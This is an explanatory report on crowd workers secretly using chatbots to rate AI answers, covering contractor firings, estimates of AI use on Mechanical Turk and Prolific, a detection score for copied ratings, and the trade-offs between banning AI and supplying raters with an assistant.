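AI text can enter a rating through a web page, or directly when a rater asks a chatbot for the verdict. Some companies dismiss raters who ask a chatbot. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing this. Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors, who stayed anonymous because they weren't allowed to speak to the press. According to one document, a project can include more than ten thousand contractors.

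Two of the three said people had been fired for using AI. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". One contractor admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two had worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to review ChatGPT's output. Mercor told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

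Some contractors review the work of others, and part of their job is to catch AI use. They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation such as too many dashes, and work finished very quickly. One document told them to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and not to tell people why they were suspected, since this would make AI use easier to hide. Reviewers may not use AI-detection programs, which the document calls unreliable, or other AI tools, including Grammarly and AI translation.

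Most of these signs appear only in writing. A rater can ask a chatbot which of two answers is better, click on its choice and add a short comment in their own words. That leaves no odd punctuation, and the rater can wait a few minutes to avoid looking too fast. A specialist who works quickly and writes formally could come under suspicion without having used AI. Contractors post examples in chat channels and ask each other whether AI wrote them. One said that the answer is usually yes, but contractors post examples they already suspect and have no sure way to check.

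The article is good evidence that some raters use AI and that employers punish them for it, because the contractors' accounts fit with Mercor's statement. Its only indication of how common this is comes from one contractor, who said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. It doesn't compare the accuracy of ratings made with and without AI. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, and a chatbot's ratings would probably have been better than those.

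### Specialist questions and five-minute limits

Raters have reason to want help when they can't skip tasks outside their expertise. Under Google's old guidelines for Gemini, quoted by Engadget, raters were to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Under the December 2024 rule, they could skip only if a large part of the information was missing or if the content was harmful enough to require a special consent form. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background, who could previously have skipped a specialised question about cardiology. Both articles rely on internal material that TechCrunch saw.

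A Google spokesperson told Engadget that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters judge only the parts they understand. The company also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a new test of whether a model's answers are accurate and detailed with respect to the material it is given. Such a test does little to show how accurate a model is when someone asks about their heart medication without supplying a document. Raters' notes that they don't know an area could be useful if Google gave those ratings less weight, but Google didn't say in its statement whether it does.

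The survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity suggests that the problem extends beyond Gemini. In the survey, 87% of workers said they regularly get tasks without adequate training. About 20% said this happened several times a day, 26% several times a week, and 37% at least once a month. Nearly half therefore faced it several times a week or more, which is a large share but smaller than the 87% figure might suggest.

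Hiring specialists doesn't guarantee that they rate questions in their own field. One worker with a PhD said their employer had recruited experts in particular areas of biology, but now gave people with and without advanced degrees the same work. Another, who had expertise in business, said a reviewer with no business expertise had marked down their response.

Of the 69% of workers whose tasks had estimated times, more than half said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. A contractor on Google projects described fact-checking all day with five minutes per task. A former worker for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Several workers said they weren't paid for time beyond the limit.

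The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), which helped produce the report, represents some of these workers and campaigns for better conditions. The researchers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints may have been more likely to take part. Neither the survey nor the interviews show how many people turn to a chatbot because of the pressure.

### The first estimates, from summaries

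Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early attempt to measure how often crowd workers use AI. Around June 2023, they paid people on Mechanical Turk $1 each to condense the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words. They collected 46 summaries from 44 workers.

The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to find the AI-written summaries. They gave it summaries that people had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed, and summaries that ChatGPT had written of the same abstracts. The classifier was right 99% of the time on examples it hadn't seen. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, identified only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

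The classifier gives each text a probability of being AI-written. Of the 46 summaries, 21 (46%) scored above 50% and 15 (33%) scored above 98%. With so few summaries, the true share of AI-written summaries could plausibly have been anywhere from 20% to 61%.

The researchers also recorded workers' keystrokes, which the classifier didn't use. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written at the stricter threshold. This supports the estimate only weakly, because even if pasting were unrelated to the classifier's labels, all five would be labeled human-written about 12% of the time. Pasting doesn't prove AI use either, since many workers pasted passages from the original abstract. Stronger evidence comes from 13 summaries with pasted text in which less than a tenth of the text matched the abstract. The classifier labeled ten of them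 as AI-written.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than 160 summaries in a follow-up on Prolific that July and estimated that AI had written 33% to 35% of them (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries where people had pasted text and 9% of the others, which is much better support for the method.

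Even a sound estimate of AI use in summarising may be a poor guide to AI use in rating. Summarising takes a person several minutes and a chatbot a few seconds, and the worker can paste in the whole task. Choosing the better of two short answers takes one click, so asking a chatbot saves less time. But a rater who would otherwise have to research a cardiology question might save more time than someone writing a summary. The journal version, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), predicted that workers would soon use AI for multiple-choice questions too, if they weren't already.

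### Newer estimates

Later estimates of AI use vary widely. At the high end, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory's studies. Some participants submitted sentences such as "I don’t experience confusion in the same way humans do".

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) shows how much AI use can depend on where workers are recruited. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to about 50 people each on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and looked for signs of AI use in copying, pasting and other behaviour. They found such signs in under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm who had used AI.

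Mechanical Turk also stood out in a study of surveys completed entirely by programs. The study flagged fewer than 1% of responses from 12 companies but about 16% from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific funded the study and employs its lead author, who thought most of the flagged responses came from older survey bots, not chatbots.

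The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, and matched the conversations by time with records of 712,930 study submissions. An AI model then classified whether ChatGPT had supplied or contributed to an answer. People also checked 100 of the submissions, and the model's agreement with them was 0.76, where 1 is perfect.

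| Study | Who took part | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, 2023, summaries | 33–46% of summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, follow-up | Prolific, 2023, summaries | 33–35% of summaries |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, 2025, short survey | over 80% of people |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 2025, short survey | under 10% of people |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026, all kinds of study | 1% of submissions |

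About 68% of the workers in the study by Sehgal and colleagues had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but it had contributed to only 1% of all submissions. That share did not detectably rise over more than three years. Twenty-one of the 408 workers made 64% of the assisted submissions.

The 1% could be too low, because about three-quarters of these workers also used other AI services, and the researchers couldn't see that use. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the group used ChatGPT every week. Either way, it is reassuring about the experiments on Prolific described earlier, including Google's, because comparing supposedly unaided raters with raters who had an assistant would have meant little if many of the unaided raters had secretly asked a chatbot.

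However, the figure is a poor guide to paid rating work. Most people who take part in online studies give opinions or make simple choices, and few would need a chatbot for that. AI use was more common in studies that took longer or paid more, and rating work can involve hours of difficult questions. People also used AI for more than writing. About 53% of the assisted submissions included a choice, a rating or another short, fixed answer, so the prediction about multiple-choice questions was right. People may still be less likely to ask for help with a rating than with writing, because studies may contain many more fixed-answer questions than writing tasks.

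### Finding copied ratings without an answer key

A rating contains no prose for a classifier to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a method that needs only the ratings and a chatbot's verdicts on the same items, not reference labels, so a company could use it without knowing the right answers.

One might expect raters who agree with others to be the reliable ones, but two people who copy the same chatbot agree with each other nearly all the time. The method therefore measures how far two raters agree beyond what the chatbot's verdicts can explain. The company sorts the items by the chatbot's verdict and, within each group, calculates:

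score = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items

The second term is how often one rater's verdict on an item matches the other rater's verdict on a different item. These matches can't come from both raters noticing the same thing, so they show how much agreement results just from both accepting most answers.

Suppose a chatbot judges 100 answers about drugs and accepts 80. Two careful raters each reject eight of those 80, and six of the eight are the same. They agree on 76 of the 80 answers, or 95%. If the company instead compares one rater's verdict on one answer with the other's verdict on a different answer, they match about 82% of the time. The score is the difference, about 13 points. A third rater copies the chatbot and accepts all 80. This rater matches a careful one 90% of the time on both the same answers and different ones, so the score is zero. Two copiers would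 agree on all 80, more than the careful raters did, but would also score zero. The company repeats this for the 20 answers the chatbot rejected and averages the two scores, giving more weight to the larger group.

A chatbot varies its answers, so the company's copy of its verdicts won't match the cheater's exactly. Zhang and colleagues tested five models and found that the copy generally didn't explain all of the cheaters' agreement, even when both sets of verdicts came from the same model. If it had, the method would work against any form of cheating. A weaker condition generally held when the company used the same model as the cheater. After they accounted for the chatbot's verdicts, two people still had more in common with each other than a person had with a copier. When the models differed, the copied verdicts often shared much more with people's. A company that doesn't know which chatbot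 its raters use can calculate the score with several and keep the lowest.

The weaker condition is enough only against simple cheating, such as copying a chatbot's answers on some items and answering others honestly or at random. It doesn't cover raters who form an opinion, ask a chatbot and combine the two, as many who check answers with AI probably do.

To test the method, the researchers took real ratings and replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common verdict. They then measured how often a real worker scored higher than a cheater, where 50% is no better than chance. On a set of 10,461 comparisons between two AI answers, the rate was 85% with the new method and 70% with the best older methods. On three sets of ratings of offensive comments, the new method's rate was 85% to 94%, only one or two percentage points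 above the best alternative. The test conditions were favourable because the cheaters and the method both used GPT-4.

An 85% success rate isn't enough to justify firing anyone. Some real workers scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had received harder items or had cheated too. Novices might do particularly badly on specialised questions. An honest rater who knows no pharmacology and accepts all 80 answers would score zero, like the copier. The score measures what a rater adds to the chatbot's verdicts, which may be what the company wants to know, but it doesn't measure honesty.

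The method can also reward shared mistakes. If two novices find the same faulty web page and both reject a correct dose of lisinopril, their agreement raises their scores. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for subjective questions and tasks where human experts are the standard. They warn that it could reward wrong answers if AI is much better than people.

### Banning AI or supplying an assistant

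A company that worries about raters copying their ratings from AI can ban AI or give every rater an assistant that it has chosen. A ban makes sense because a company that pays for human judgments could get an AI model's judgments more cheaply from the model itself, and a rater who passes these off as their own misleads the company into thinking a person has confirmed them.

Asking people not to use AI has mixed results. In their follow-up, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the summarising task. AI use fell from an estimated 27.6% to 24.0% when they asked people not to use it, and to about 16% when they also disabled pasting or showed the abstract as an image. Xu and Malkin found no sign of AI use among 50 Prolific workers they had asked to avoid it. But they found it in fewer than five of the 50 workers who received no such request, so the difference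 could be due to chance.

Enforcement seems weak too. Sehgal and colleagues identified 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies that explicitly prohibited AI and where researchers had decided whether to pay. The researchers paid for all 60. Some may have suspected AI use and paid anyway, as Xu and Malkin did. Employers like Mercor evidently act more firmly, but they have the same difficulty spotting a copied rating.

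The scope of a ban on AI is also unclear. A rater who searches Google for a drug's dose may see an AI Overview before any web page, and could break a strict ban without meaning to. If the company also forbids search engines, the rater loses access to the official prescribing information.

A ban may also make ratings less accurate. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, about 9% of 928 Prolific participants gave answers that appeared to come from AI or another person, and they scored better than the rest. The summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues classed as AI-written kept 40% of the original's key terms, compared with 31% for the others. But neither task involved catching a chatbot's errors, and people who copy a chatbot could do well on both and still approve its wrong answers.

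If the company supplied the assistant, it could choose a model that tends to make different errors from the rated model, or show raters evidence without a verdict, which worked best in Google's first experiment. But every rater would see the same mistakes. Companies often have several people rate the same answer so that one person's error matters less, and this fails if they all follow the same tool.

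Suppose five raters judge each answer and the majority decides. Without the AI assistant, each rater accepts 30% of wrong answers, and their errors are independent. The assistant accepts 20%, and its errors are independent of theirs. Raters who have the assistant always follow it.

| Raters who follow the assistant | Wrong answers the majority accepts |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| One | 14% |
| Two | 15% |
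| Three or more | 20% |

If all five raters use the assistant, each becomes more accurate, but their majority vote becomes less accurate. The result is best when only one rater uses it, because that rater becomes more accurate and the other four can still outvote them when the assistant is wrong. Real novices share misconceptions, so their majority would do worse than 16%, and giving everyone an assistant would then look better by comparison. Raters also don't always follow an assistant. Even so, a company could keep some raters unaided on each answer.

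A ban doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Raters who break it may all consult the same popular chatbot, and about 63% of the Prolific workers whom Sehgal and colleagues surveyed used ChatGPT at least weekly. Their ratings could then share errors, as they could with a supplied assistant, but the company wouldn't know which ratings were affected and couldn't rely on raters to tell it. In the study by Veselovsky and colleagues, only 11 of the 31 people who gave themselves away by finishing implausibly fast or pasting in traces of ChatGPT's web page admitted to using AI. If the company supplies the assistant, it can record what each rater saw. If it later learns that the assistant marked a wrong dose of lisinopril as correct, it can find the ratings that relied on that answer and have them rechecked.
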